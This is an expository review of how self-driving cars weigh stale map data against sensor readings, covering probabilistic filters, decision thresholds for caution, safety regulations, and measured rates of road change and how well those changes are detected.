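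If three cars in quick succession pass the sign in the month-old stop sign record without detecting it, the chance that it is still standing falls to 95%, then 67%, then 17%. For the two-year-old record, the chance falls to 7% after two such cars. A map company that deletes an entry once the chance drops below 20% would therefore need three reports for the newer record and two for the older one, whereas the company in the earlier example required three reports for every change.

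Rosen and colleagues compared the filter in simulation with a robot that relied only on its latest reading. Each simulated object vanished at a random time, and the robot returned at irregular intervals. When the detector missed present objects 10% of the time and falsely reported absent ones 10% of the time, a larger share of the objects the filter removed were really gone, and it caught more of the disappearances. When the detector was very accurate or visits were rare, however, relying on the latest reading could give more accurate estimates on average than a filter with no information about how long objects last, because that filter kept lowering the probability it assigned to objects that were still in place.

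The filter assumes that one reading's error doesn't make the next error more likely, that the error rates are known, and that anything that vanishes has gone for good. The last assumption is a problem if the city puts a knocked-down stop sign back up, because once the probability of presence is low, new sightings raise it only slowly. *Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a second filter for reappearance. It switches to that filter when the probability of presence drops below 5% and switches back when the probability rises above 95%.

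They tested this on over 30 days of photographs of a car park, predicting whether each of 28 spaces would be occupied. The score averaged the accuracy for occupied spaces and the accuracy for empty ones, so guessing scores about 50%. At its best, Perpetua scored 82.3% and the persistence filter 51.2%. But a variant of the persistence filter that gave extra weight to the latest reading scored 81.3%, so a much simpler change achieved most of the gain. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* describes a later system that blends the two filters instead of switching between them.

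### Change that follows a timetable

Gradually lowering trust in an aging map works poorly for a door that opens every morning. A robot that saw the door closed at night becomes less sure that it is closed, but never learns to expect it open at ten. In *Spectral Analysis for Long-Term Robotic Mapping*, Krajník, Fentanes and colleagues (2014) criticized maps that handle change by "memory decay" for this reason. They thought this method suited only places that change slowly, and proposed storing the regular pattern of the changes.

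In Krajník, Fentanes and colleagues' *FreMEn*, the probability that a door is open, or a landmark visible, is a sum of waves:

p(t) = p₀ + Σ pⱼ cos(ωⱼt + φⱼ)

Here p₀ is the long-run average. Each wave stands for one cycle, such as a day or a year, with its own strength pⱼ, frequency ωⱼ and timing φⱼ. Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into waves, picks out the strongest cycles in the robot's past observations. In one test, a robot photographed five places in a Prague park every month for a year. The following year, it recognised its location more reliably when it used the landmarks that the waves predicted for each date than when it used the most stable landmarks all year round.

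This forecast ignores what the robot saw five minutes ago. Krajník, Fentanes and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent Localization and Life-long Mapping in Changing Environments*, therefore joined it to decaying trust in the last look:

p(t) = w·s + (1 − w)·F(t), where w = exp(−(t − t₀)/T)

Here s is the state last observed, at time t₀ (1 for open, 0 for closed), T is the average time between changes, and F(t) is the forecast from the waves. As an invented example, suppose a robot saw a cupboard door closed at 8 a.m., the door changes every four hours on average, and the forecast gives an 80% chance that it is open at noon. At 8:01, the robot should be almost certain that the door is closed. By noon, the weight w has dropped to 0.37, and the chance that the door is open is 0.63 × 80%, or about 51%.

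The researchers tested this on a robot patrolling an open-plan office where about 20 people left cupboard doors open during the day. The robot had to break off normal driving and recover 21 times in 20 weekday patrols using a map with no timetable, and 13 times in 20 patrols using predicted maps. On quiet weekends, it did so three times in 20 patrols. The result is encouraging, but the numbers are small and the timetable removed less than half of the extra weekday recoveries.

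A frequency-based map fails when past changes followed no regular cycle or when the cycle stops. The office robot considered only cycles from one hour to one day, so it couldn't learn that weekends differ from weekdays. The map is also slow to reflect a permanent change, because its long-run average weights all past observations equally. If a robot has found a door open a thousand times and somebody then locks it for good, the average needs another thousand observations to fall to one half.

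Bad data can also do lasting damage. In a replay of 70 patrols, one faulty map at run 36 corrupted the whole model. The remedy was to reject any new map that differed too much from the prediction. This protects the robot from its own mapping errors, but it would also make the robot reject an accurate map after a builder moved a wall. Krajník and colleagues planned to keep rejected maps as alternatives in case the change was real.

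### Spotting the break

Change-point detection looks for the moment when a series of readings starts to follow a new pattern. It suits a kerb that has moved, because the system has to work out which old measurements still apply. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes the standard Bayesian method. Its central quantity is the run length, the number of readings since the last change. With each new reading, the run either grows by one or drops to zero. The chance of a drop is called the hazard, and a constant hazard of 1 in 250 means that a change comes every 250 readings on average.

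Suppose that 40 passing cars measured a kerb at about 0 cm and the next few measure it at about 30 cm. If the run is still unbroken, the next reading should again be near 0 cm, so each reading at 30 cm makes this hypothesis less probable. The hypothesis that a new run has just begun initially allows a wide range of positions, so the new readings are consistent with it. After a few cars it becomes much the more probable of the two, and the kerb's estimated position then depends on the new readings alone. Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements taken while drilling a well, and the run length dropped to zero where the readings shifted abruptly.

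The method assumes that readings within a run vary independently around the same pattern, and that the pattern after a change is unrelated to the one before. The second assumption often fails on roads. A crew may repaint a lane line a few centimetres from the old one, and a lane that reverses every afternoon returns to a state the car has already recorded. Discarding the old data in these cases loses useful information.

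*Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) notes that the standard method finds many false change points when the data contain outliers. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) attributes this to Bayesian updating itself, which gives a single extreme reading too much weight. Both papers offer versions of the method that limit the influence of such readings.

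Robust methods can be slow to detect changes, however. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (2016) applied one to well-drilling data, and it detected each change, except the last, 21 to 27 readings late. Tuning the method can shorten the lag, but outliers then cause more mistakes. If each passing car supplied one reading, the same lag would last five or six hours on the main road in the earlier example, and seven to nine months on the quiet lane.

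### Nobody knows the change rate

The stop-sign probabilities in the table depend heavily on an invented rate. For the two-year-old record, a rate of 0.1% a month would leave an 81% chance that the sign is still standing after one look without a detection, while a rate of 2% a month would leave 14%. Critics can fairly say that a formula with such an input only presents a guess in mathematical form.

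Rosen and colleagues suggest spreading the uncertainty over a range of rates, then using the object's own history to narrow the range. Suppose that rates of 0.1% and 2% a month are equally likely at first. If the sign is still standing after ten years, the probability of the lower rate rises to 91%. A sign that has lasted a long time is therefore more likely to keep standing, even though the age of the first record has no effect once the rate is known.

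Canh and colleagues go further and give each object its own rate. For a new object, their system finds training objects of similar appearance and size and bases its first estimate on how long those stayed in place. It then updates the estimate each time it observes the object. Suppose a mug starts with a 61% chance of staying put for another day. With perfect observations and their settings, ten days without moving would raise that to 70%, and moving every second day would lower it to 58%.

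Learning from similar objects was better than a persistence filter with a single rate at predicting which objects would stay in place in 116 of 120 simulated sequences, and it made about half as many confident errors. A hand-made table of lifetimes did worse than the single rate. But on a small set of real rooms where objects moved between nearly every pair of visits, the single rate predicted better in four rooms out of five. Learning from similar objects helps only if objects keep behaving as the similar ones did.

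An object's surroundings can also indicate how soon it will move. Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas (2026), in *PreSIST*, point out that a car at a traffic light will leave within seconds while a parked one may stay for hours. They ask a model that handles both images and text to estimate how long it would take for a quarter of such objects to move, and for three quarters, then fit a survival curve through the two times. The model's estimates were 0.4 and 20 seconds for a car in a driving lane, and one and six hours for a parked car.

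They then used the curves to help locate a camera in a grocery store from a map up to five days old. Dropping map points with less than a 25% chance of having survived cut the average position error from 13.1 to 11.5 cm and more than halved the computing time. The same reasoning might give a road sign on a portable stand an expected life of days and one bolted to a post an expected life of years.

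### One crew changes everything at once

The persistence filter treats each object separately, but a crew that rebuilds a junction may remove the sign, repaint the lines and move the kerb in one night. Suppose half of all sign removals happen in such rebuilds. A hidden sign recorded a month ago has a 99.5% chance of still standing. If the car can see that the other stop sign at the junction has gone, that chance drops to about 50%, but separate filters would leave it at 99.5%.

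*Online Probabilistic Change Detection in Feature-Based Maps* (Nobre, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) links the filters of objects that stand close together and that the robot first observed at about the same time. This also helps when the robot mistakes a moved object for one still in place. After a simulated landmark was moved by one metre, the robot matched the new sightings to the old map entry, so a separate filter's confidence in that entry rose even though the entry was wrong. The linked filter's confidence fell because the robot had already detected that neighbouring landmarks were gone.

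The links work only after the robot has recognised at least one change in the group. When the researchers shifted groups of landmarks in data from a real robot, its position error grew with shifts of up to 15 cm and dropped only at about 40 cm. A lane line repainted 15 cm away could therefore go unnoticed. Grouping by distance can also link a sign to the kerb beside it, although a city may well remove one and leave the other.

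### Errors that repeat

A camera takes many images as a car approaches a junction, and a filter that treats each one as independent evidence becomes far too confident. With the invented numbers above, ten images without a detection would cut the chance that the month-old sign is standing to about one in 45 million. But if low sun blinds the camera, the glare will affect all ten images, so the last nine add almost no evidence about the sign.

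The calculation can account for this by including the shared cause. Suppose something blinds the camera for the whole approach on 5% of passes, and the rest of its 10% error rate varies from image to image. After ten images without a detection, the chance that the sign is standing is then 92%, barely lower than the 95% after one. The error rates can also change between looks, as Rosen and colleagues and Nobre and colleagues note, so a look blocked by a lorry need not change the estimate.

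That repair works only if the car can detect that its view is poor. A faded sign that the network never recognises is harder to allow for, because every car with the same software will miss it in any weather, and their reports will look like independent agreement. The sign's history helps somewhat. If the fleet detected a sign on every pass until Tuesday and never since, somebody has probably removed it, but a sign that the cameras have often missed may well still be there.

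## The case for acting on the more cautious reading

A car can be right to stop even when there is a 78% chance that the stop sign is gone. In the earlier example, that is the probability when the car's record of the sign is five years old and its camera detects nothing. If the car always acted on the more likely possibility, it would drive past a real stop sign in more than one such case in five. The right choice depends on both how often each mistake would happen and how much harm it would do.

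### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_false the cost of needless caution and C_miss the cost of carrying on when the hazard is real. Caution is a mistake only if there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_false. Carrying on is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p · C_miss. Caution is cheaper on average when p · C_miss is larger than (1 − p) · C_false, which rearranges to

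p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose that running a real stop sign is 50 times as bad as stopping where there is none. The car should then stop whenever the chance of a sign is above 1/51, or about 2%. With the invented rates used earlier, a single look that detects no sign would bring the chance below 2% only if the record were at least about 30 years old. The 50-to-1 ratio is also invented, but its exact value often doesn't matter. If there is a 22% chance that the sign is standing, the car should stop at any ratio above about 3.5 to 1.

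Repeated looks can bring the chance that the sign is still standing below the threshold much sooner. For the month-old record, five cars in a row would have to detect no sign, assuming their errors are independent. The map company with the 20% cut-off would delete the entry after three, and its cars would no longer have a map entry to make them stop at a corner where they still should. A more careful company would mark the entry as doubtful and keep it until the chance fell below 2%. If glare blinds the camera on 5% of passes, even the five-year-old sign would still have about a 14% chance of standing after ten images from a single approach showed nothing, so those images would not be enough to delete it.

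The threshold is higher on a freeway, where a needless halt is itself dangerous. If the harm from such a halt is 10 and the harm from entering a closed lane is 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. A 5% chance of a closure therefore does not justify halting on the freeway, although a 5% chance of a stop sign justifies stopping at a junction.

Without a threshold for how likely a change must be before the car acts on it, a cautious car would never have a reason to drive on, because the city could have put up a stop sign at any junction that morning and a crew could have closed any lane. If the chance of a new stop sign is one in 10,000, the car should keep going unless missing a sign is at least about 10,000 times as bad as stopping when there isn't one.

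### Caution has no fixed direction

Relying on a map that may be out of date is cautious for some changes and reckless for others. A car that does so will still stop where a stop sign may have been removed, but it could also drive into a barrier that a crew has just put across the road.

| Conflict | Cautious reading | Which should usually win | What could change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects a barrier that the map lacks | The barrier is there | Perception | The map shows something at that spot that often causes false detections |
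| The map shows a barrier that the car doesn't detect | The barrier is still there | Memory | The car has a clear view of empty space where the barrier was |
| The map and the camera give different speed limits | Usually the lower limit | Perception after a clear sign, memory if no sign is in view | The sign applies to another road, or the lower limit is far below the speed of traffic |
| The map shows an open lane that a crew may have closed | The lane is closed | Perception, once the lane is in view | A warning from another car or merging traffic ahead |

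A map that shows no barrier is weak evidence that the road is clear, because a crew can put one up in minutes. The car should brake for a barrier it detects, even though the detection can be wrong. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for driving systems that cause danger without any fault (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. If the map shows a sign at exactly that spot, the car has some reason to doubt the detection but shouldn't dismiss it, because a real vehicle may have stopped beneath the sign.

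When a barrier on the map seems to be missing, the car can usually keep clear of the barrier's mapped position with little inconvenience. It can therefore wait for strong evidence, such as a clear lidar reading, before it treats the barrier as gone.

The lower speed limit is not always the safer one to follow. If the map gives 80 km/h and the camera reads 50, slowing to 50 usually adds only a little time to the trip. But the sign may be for a slip road, and a car that suddenly drops to 50 on a motorway could be hit from behind. A clear sign on the car's own road should override the map because it may be newer. If no sign is in view, a mapped limit is better evidence than a neural network's estimate based on similar roads.

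The map shows the lane as open because a crew put out the cones only last night. The closure is around a bend, so the car's sensors may not detect it at first. Once the lane comes into view, the car has to rely on its sensors. Until then, it can do little more than slow down if it has some other sign of trouble.

A simple policy that covers most of these cases is to treat a hazard as real if either source shows it. Suppose the map lacks 5% of real hazards and the camera misses 10%. If their errors are unrelated, the policy will miss only 0.5% of hazards. It will also cause more false alarms. If each source shows a hazard at 1% of the places that have none, the car will be needlessly cautious at about 2% of them.

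The policy doesn't help when neither choice is safer. If the map shows a lane line a metre to the left of where the camera detects it, moving either way could take the car into another lane.

### What the rules require

Safety standards tend to require developers to provide evidence that a vehicle is safe, without specifying how it should combine its map and its sensors. ISO includes maps in its assessment wherever they can affect safety. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, the same two quantities the threshold uses, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give either mistake. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on "valid societal moral concepts", so a company could hardly justify basing C_miss on its own repair bills.

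UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for the developer to provide a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. UL, which publishes the standard, lists data integrity and life-cycle concerns among the topics, and a developer would presumably have to address outdated maps under both. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard does not require any particular technology or design. A developer may therefore favour the map or the camera if it can defend the choice. In the 2023 edition, UL calls the standard's requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

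The European Union has more specific rules for intelligent speed assistance, a system that warns drivers who exceed the limit or holds down the car's speed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets carmakers work out the limit from road signs, roadside signals, map data or a combination of these. In one test, testers choose at least three speed signs whose positions must not be in the car's map. The car must display each new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. The aim is for cars to recognise temporary signs at roadworks, and a car that used only its stored map would fail. A car without a camera could still pass by using live reports from other vehicles.

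The Commission also requires a drive of about 400 km on public roads. The system must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance, and for at least 80% on each of three road types. Signs partly hidden behind leaves or parked vehicles normally don't count, although a map would help most with these. A carmaker may ask the testers to count them if its system gets them right. The Commission mentions this option especially for systems that combine a camera, satellite positioning and digital maps, which it calls "the preferred option with the greatest reliability".

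Carmakers that use maps must offer updates at least once a year, free until the car is seven years old. This requirement is loose. If 6% of speed limits changed each year, a car that used only its map would still be right about 94% of the time just before an update. It could pass the long drive and show its weakness only at the unmapped signs.

Map updates also depend on road authorities passing on changes. *EU Member States take an axe to digital speed limit map data* (2023), from the European road-safety group ETSC, reported that governments were trying to exempt most roads from a proposed duty to update speed-limit data.

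If the system can't determine the speed limit because a sign is missing or ambiguous, the car must tell the driver. It may display an assumed limit, but only with a prominent question mark beside it. This is sensible when a human driver can look at the road and decide, but a driverless car has to determine the limit itself or stop safely.

### When the car cannot go on

Engineers call the outcome of a safe stop a minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines it as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". ISO defines it more loosely, as a vehicle state that reduces risk when the car can't complete its trip, and doesn't mention stopping.

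ISO treats this condition as one possible result of a fallback, which is the response to a failure, a detected weakness in the system or potentially hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of a sensor blocked by ice. A serious mismatch between the map and the road could reasonably trigger a fallback too, but the car may be able to continue safely on its sensors alone.

The best place to stop depends on the road and the problem. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, suggests that a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, describes similar guidance proposed for a draft United Nations regulation. Its examples include stopping in the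 lane or on the shoulder, leaving the highway before stopping, and driving to the nearest parking spot.

That regulation is not yet in force. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

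### When caution causes harm

Critics object that a habitually cautious car blocks roads, risks being hit from behind and leads people to ignore its warnings. Robotaxis have slowed or stalled in traffic when their software was unsure of the road. The European Commission also recognises that needless caution can be dangerous, since its rules list both false and missed detections as possible sources of hazards in automated driving.

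A cautious system may produce many false alarms. At the threshold probability of 1/51, a car stops needlessly 50 times for every real sign. People who receive 50 false warnings for each true one will probably stop paying attention. The European Commission seems to have had a similar concern about speed assistance. It limits each warning sound to five seconds "in order to minimise driver annoyance", and requires carmakers to report how much drivers switch the system off or override it.

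Developers can answer part of the objection by including these harms in C_false. If a following driver hits the car in one out of every 1,000 needless stops, and such a crash is 2,000 times as bad as the delay, C_false rises from 1 to 3. This raises the threshold from 2% to about 6%.

The harm from an unnecessary stop also depends on what other cars do. If a whole fleet has the same wrong map entry, every car may stop in the same place, and together they could block an ambulance that would have got past a single stopped car. A developer that considers each car separately will therefore set C_false too low.

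The draft UN regulation prohibits unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify that normal driving doesn't violate this requirement, even if others have to adjust their speed. The examples include slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. Stopping briefly for a sign that is no longer there would probably be acceptable too, but stopping in a freeway lane because of a small doubt might not be.

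Defenders of caution reply that a car which recognises a conflict early can do something milder than halt. Suppose that slowing down on the freeway costs only 1 if the lane is open, and reduces the cost of entering a closure from 100 to 20. The expected costs are then

- carry on: 100p
- slow down: (1 − p) + 20p
- halt: 10(1 − p)

Slowing down is the best choice when the chance of a closure is between about 1% and 31%. If a warning from another car suggests a 20% chance, a car following the simple 9% threshold would halt, at an expected loss of 8. Slowing down would reduce the expected loss to 4.8 and give the sensors more time to examine the lane. The European Commission includes temporary speed reductions among the ways an automated vehicle can respond to difficult conditions. But slowing down only works if the car knows about the problem early, which may take a map or a warning from the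 fleet.

The car can also ask a person for help. Under the Commission's 2022 definitions, a remote operator may change the route or confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposes, but may not drive the car. The operator can confirm a manoeuvre only while the car is stopped, so the car could already be blocking the road when help arrives. The UN rules on remote assistance are less developed, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group listed it among the matters its original texts did not address.

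If another road is available, the car can avoid the doubtful place by rerouting. But the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains rules for heavy driverless trucks, notes that a detour may lie outside a truck's operational design domain, the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. The truck may then need to enter a minimal risk condition, so a detour around a possible freeway closure could leave it stopped on a smaller road, where other vehicles may find it harder to pass.

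## How often roads change, and how well a vehicle can tell

The four views differ first on how often roads change and how reliably a car detects those changes. If changes are rare, an old map is usually right, and a camera image that contradicts it deserves some suspicion. If cars detect nearly every change, a stale map does little harm, because the car can stop relying on the map when it detects a change. The stop-sign examples so far have mostly used invented rates of change and detection.

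### Counting changes in six cities

*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) reported the first public measurements. The fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving company, recorded the data in six US cities between May 2020 and March 2021. The dataset contains 1,043 drives of about 54 seconds each, with camera images, lidar readings and the HD map the car was using. The map was out of date in more than 200 of them. Three panels of reviewers in turn identified, confirmed and described each change.

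The change rate was estimated by dividing each city into tiles 30 metres square and counting those where lanes or pedestrian crossings changed within five months. The count included only tiles that the fleet had visited at least five times, because a change in a less-visited tile could easily have gone unrecorded.

| City | Tiles changed per 1,000 in five months | Per 1,000 in a year at the same pace |
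|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 | 16 |
| Detroit | 5.6 | 13 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 | 11 |
| Miami | 3.8 | 9 |
| Austin | 0.9 | 2 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 | 2 |

The tenfold spread makes it hard to discount map entries by age. At these rates, a Palo Alto entry unchecked for two years is about as reliable as a Pittsburgh entry unchecked for eleven weeks.

A car enters a changed tile less often than the table might suggest. Lambert and Hays put the chance at about 5.5 in 100,000 each time a car enters a tile, or roughly one changed tile every 340 miles. The chance is this low partly because cars enter a busy tile many times before it changes, and presumably also because Argo corrected its map once it knew of a change. If every road in the United States changed as often as these city streets, American drivers would enter changed tiles about 9.5 billion times a year. Lambert and Hays call this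 an upper bound because it applies the city rate to highways too.

Even in Pittsburgh, 993 tiles in 1,000 had the same lanes and crossings after five months, which is encouraging for people who favour a well-kept map. But the count covers only permanent changes to lanes and crossings, and the researchers say that temporary changes are far more common in cities. They leave cones, barriers and closed lanes to the software that detects objects around the car. They also leave traffic signs to that software, so these figures wouldn't include the missing stop sign.

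This division makes some sense, because a camera can recognise a traffic cone without a map, but a car can discover that a lane line has vanished only by comparing the road with a record of it. However, a car that relies on its map for the lane layout must also work out which lane the cones close, which is harder than detecting them.

### What one alarm is worth

Lambert and Hays also trained networks to detect the changes. Their most successful design draws the map as it would appear from the car's front camera, using lidar to leave out anything hidden from view so that the network doesn't mistake a crossing behind a bus for one the city has removed. The network takes this drawing, the camera image and a rough labelling of the image's contents, and decides whether the map matches the road.

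One of the better versions caught 67% of the visible changes and wrongly flagged 22% of the unchanged scenes. Another caught 72% but wrongly flagged 26%. Those figures may sound tolerable, but unchanged scenes are so much more common than changed ones that nearly all the alarms would be false. If cars make independent errors, the odds that a tile has changed after n alarms in a row are

odds after n alarms = odds before × (0.67 / 0.22)ⁿ

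Each alarm roughly triples the odds. They start at about 1 to 18,000, so after one alarm they are about 1 to 6,000. The table also covers a map that nobody corrects for five months in a city where 0.4% of tiles change over that time. If the changes come at a steady pace, an average of 0.2% of tiles are out of date during those months.

| Alarms in a row | Chance of a real change, at the rate Argo's cars met them | Chance of a real change, map left uncorrected |
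|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 6 | 4% | 62% |
| 9 | 55% | 98% |
| 12 | 97% | 99.9% |

An alarm is therefore less likely to be correct when the map is well maintained. At the rate Argo's cars encountered changes, nine alarms must agree before a real change is as likely as not, compared with six on the neglected map. The map company in the earlier example edited its map after three reports. If it used this detector on a map as good as Argo's, it would make more than 600 wrong edits for every correct one.

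Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. If it encountered changes as often as Argo's fleet did and ran this detector once in every tile, the detector would raise about 8,000 correct alarms and 47 million false ones a week. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 22% of unchanged scenes to about one in 27,000.

Getting nine alarms also takes more than nine cars, because a third of the cars that pass a real change raise no alarm. Each pass without an alarm is evidence that nothing has changed, so it takes about 21 passes on average to reach even odds. With the traffic assumed earlier, that is five hours on the main road, eleven days on the side street and seven months on the quiet lane.

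These numbers also count against the cautious view. By the threshold rule, a one in 6,000 chance justifies caution only if missing the change is at least about 6,000 times as bad as being careful unnecessarily. A car that slowed down for every alarm would slow down about every 140 metres. A single alarm may still justify a response that has almost no downside, such as saving the images or having the next car check.

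### Cars that make the same mistake

The table assumes independent errors, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake, as with the faded sign earlier. Suppose one unchanged tile in 1,000 contains something that sets off a false alarm on every pass, such as a crossing so faded that the network no longer recognises it. Such tiles would outnumber the changed ones by 18 to 1. Even if a hundred cars in a row raised an alarm at the same tile, the chance that the road had changed would be at most about 5%.

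In *ExelMap*, Wild, Ericson and colleagues (2024) observed failures of this kind. Their system marks each element of the old map as unchanged, added or removed. They tested it on 66 real changes to pedestrian crossings from the *Trust, but Verify* drives, and on four drives with no changes. It made mistakes where paint had faded or where vehicles or other objects partly hid a crossing. Crossings at the edge of the camera's view also tended to look new to the system until the car got closer.

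Their results also allow a rough check on whether errors cluster. At its strictest setting, the system correctly classified about 97% of unchanged frames, and a drive had about 100 frames. If errors were independent from frame to frame, only about one unchanged drive in 20 would have had no false alarms, but three of the four had none. Four drives is a very small sample, but independent errors would produce a result that good less than once in 2,000 tries. The errors probably came in runs, so a burst of alarms from one drive should count as little more than a single alarm.

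The remedy depends on what causes the repeated error. A parked lorry will usually have gone by the next day, so nine alarms spread over a week are better evidence of a real change than nine in an hour. Waiting doesn't help with faded paint, but the tile's history can. If the alarms go back to the day the company mapped the place, they probably don't point to a recent change. The company could also have a different network check the images, as long as that network didn't learn the same mistakes from the same training data.

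### A high score for what stayed the same

After detecting a change, a system has to map the road as it is now. To test this, researchers need an old map, current sensor data and a correct new map of the same place. *Trust, but Verify* included no correct new maps for the places that had changed. Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025), in *ArgoTweak*, drew such maps for 111 drives, nearly all of which contained real changes, and used those drives for testing.

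Real changes were too scarce to train on, so the researchers took accurate maps from 697 drives and edited them by hand into plausible older versions, for example by turning a vehicle lane back into a cycle lane. They recorded each edit separately, so a network could learn that one lane was new while only the marking had changed on the lane beside it.

A network that drew the road from camera images alone scored 39.4 mAP. The same kind of network scored 77.7 when it also had an old map as input, because most of an old map is still correct. But when the researchers scored changed and unchanged elements separately, a network trained to tell them apart scored 79.0 on the unchanged elements and only 14.7 on the changed ones. This difference isn't visible in its overall score of 77.5.

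The failure is hard to see in the overall score, partly because few things change. Suppose that 1% of a map's elements have changed, and that the overall score is a simple weighted average. If a network improved its score on the changed elements from 15 to 79, its overall score would rise by only about 0.6 points. A researcher might reasonably dismiss that gain as noise, even though the network would have gone from mostly copying the old map to being able to update it.

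The other reason is that the overall score measures only where things are. A lane counts as correct if it is within one, two or three metres of its true position, depending on the setting, whatever its type of marking. If a crew repaints a dashed line as a solid one, a network that copies the dashed line gets full marks, even though a driver may no longer be allowed to cross it. The separate score for changed elements is stricter, because the network must draw the element in the right place and recognise that it has changed. Some of the gap between 79.0 and 14.7 therefore comes from failing to recognise changes rather than from drawing them badly.

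ExelMap showed the same pattern, scoring 82 out of 100 for all the crossings in the updated map but 19 for those that had changed. It was also much better at detecting new crossings than removed ones. At its most sensitive setting, it detected 87% of frames with a new crossing but only 12% of those with a removed one. This is surprising, since the old map shows where to look for a removed crossing. The researchers attribute the gap to their training data, which had about nine additions for every removal. A car with this fault would keep giving way at crossings that no longer exist, which is a nuisance but safer than missing new ones.

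Adding a new object to a map can be hard even when the system knows where the change is. Lin and colleagues tested this on maps made of millions of 3D points, from which they had deleted objects such as buildings and signs. They gave three image-to-3D systems the exact outline of each missing object in the camera images. The rebuilt points were typically about 11 metres from their correct positions, because the images gave no absolute distances and the systems had to line up their own 3D models with the old map. Removing an outdated object was far easier once the system had its outline, with a typical error of 3 cm.

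### Practising on artificial changes

ExelMap's training data was lopsided because ExelMap, like most of this research, imitates road changes by editing accurate maps. A program can imitate a new crossing by deleting a real one from the map, so that the camera shows a crossing that the map lacks. Imitating a removed crossing is harder, because somebody has to add a false one to the map where a city might plausibly have painted it. Wild and colleagues had to do part of this work by hand. When they reduced the number of examples of new crossings to match the number of removed ones, the system became worse at detecting new crossings.

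Programs can make both kinds of edit, but a network may learn to recognise the program's edits instead of changes in the road. Lambert and Hays trained one network on the map alone. On artificial changes, its average accuracy on changed and unchanged scenes was 84%, the same as a detector that also used camera images. Without those images, it could only have been detecting that something about the edited maps looked wrong. On real changes, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the detector with the camera fell to 72%.

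The map-only network's small remaining success may reflect a real pattern. Cities often make irregular junctions more uniform, for example by adding three crossings to a junction that has only one, or by removing that one. An irregular junction on a map is therefore slightly more likely to be out of date.

To measure how much hand-made changes help, Wild and colleagues trained one network on changes that a program generated by fixed rules and another on changes they made by hand. The first network's average accuracy in detecting changes was 36.0 points lower on real changes than on artificial ones, and the second's was 3.5 points lower. But the second network reached only about 65% on real changes, so it can't have scored much above 68% on artificial ones. The first may have scored above 90% on artificial changes and still been little better than guessing on real ones.

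Realistic practice changes, then, mainly help a company estimate more accurately how its detector will perform. They have not yet made the detector good. In *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, Bateman (2024) used several years of autonomous driving data to test networks trained on artificially altered maps. A substantial gap remained between artificial and real changes, whichever kinds of alteration the training included.

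### Detection in 2026

Results for more recent systems are better, but mostly for different tasks. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation on change detection of high-definition (HD) map based on sequential model*, use a network that combines evidence from a series of observations instead of judging each one alone. On their own dataset, it raised the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, by 7.79%, but overall accuracy by only 0.118%. The small rise in accuracy would make sense if most of each map was unchanged and earlier methods already got that part right.

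The largest claims come from companies that update maps on servers. *PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at AutoNavi, Alibaba's map service, which covers 16 million kilometres of road in more than 360 Chinese cities. The system works out how roads connect inside junctions, where lanes merge or split, and which areas vehicles may drive on. It scored above 98% for quality on all three tasks and cut the cost of manual checking by 95%. AutoNavi now updates its map hourly instead of weekly.

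Earlier stages of AutoNavi's process supply the positions of the roads and lanes, and the system only has to interpret them, so its 98% doesn't mean that a car can detect 98% of changes. Baidu's results also need careful reading. Its cars first pick out stretches of road that may have changed, so real changes should be much more common in what its network receives than on the streets as a whole. The same network would report far more false changes for each real one if it had to search every street.

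Public detectors have hardly improved since 2021 at spotting real changes to lanes and crossings. The best 2021 detector averaged 73% across changed and unchanged scenes, and the ArgoTweak networks of 2025 averaged between 64% and 71%. The tests aren't identical, and ArgoTweak's networks used only cameras, but there is no sign of the large improvement a car would need before it could rely on its own alarms. Lambert and Hays wrote in 2021 that "a large gap still exists" before such a model would be accurate enough for use in a vehicle. That still seems right, and RTMap's detection rate of about half is consistent with it. One obstacle is the shortage of real examples, which *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) may ease with a new dataset that covers many roads more than once.

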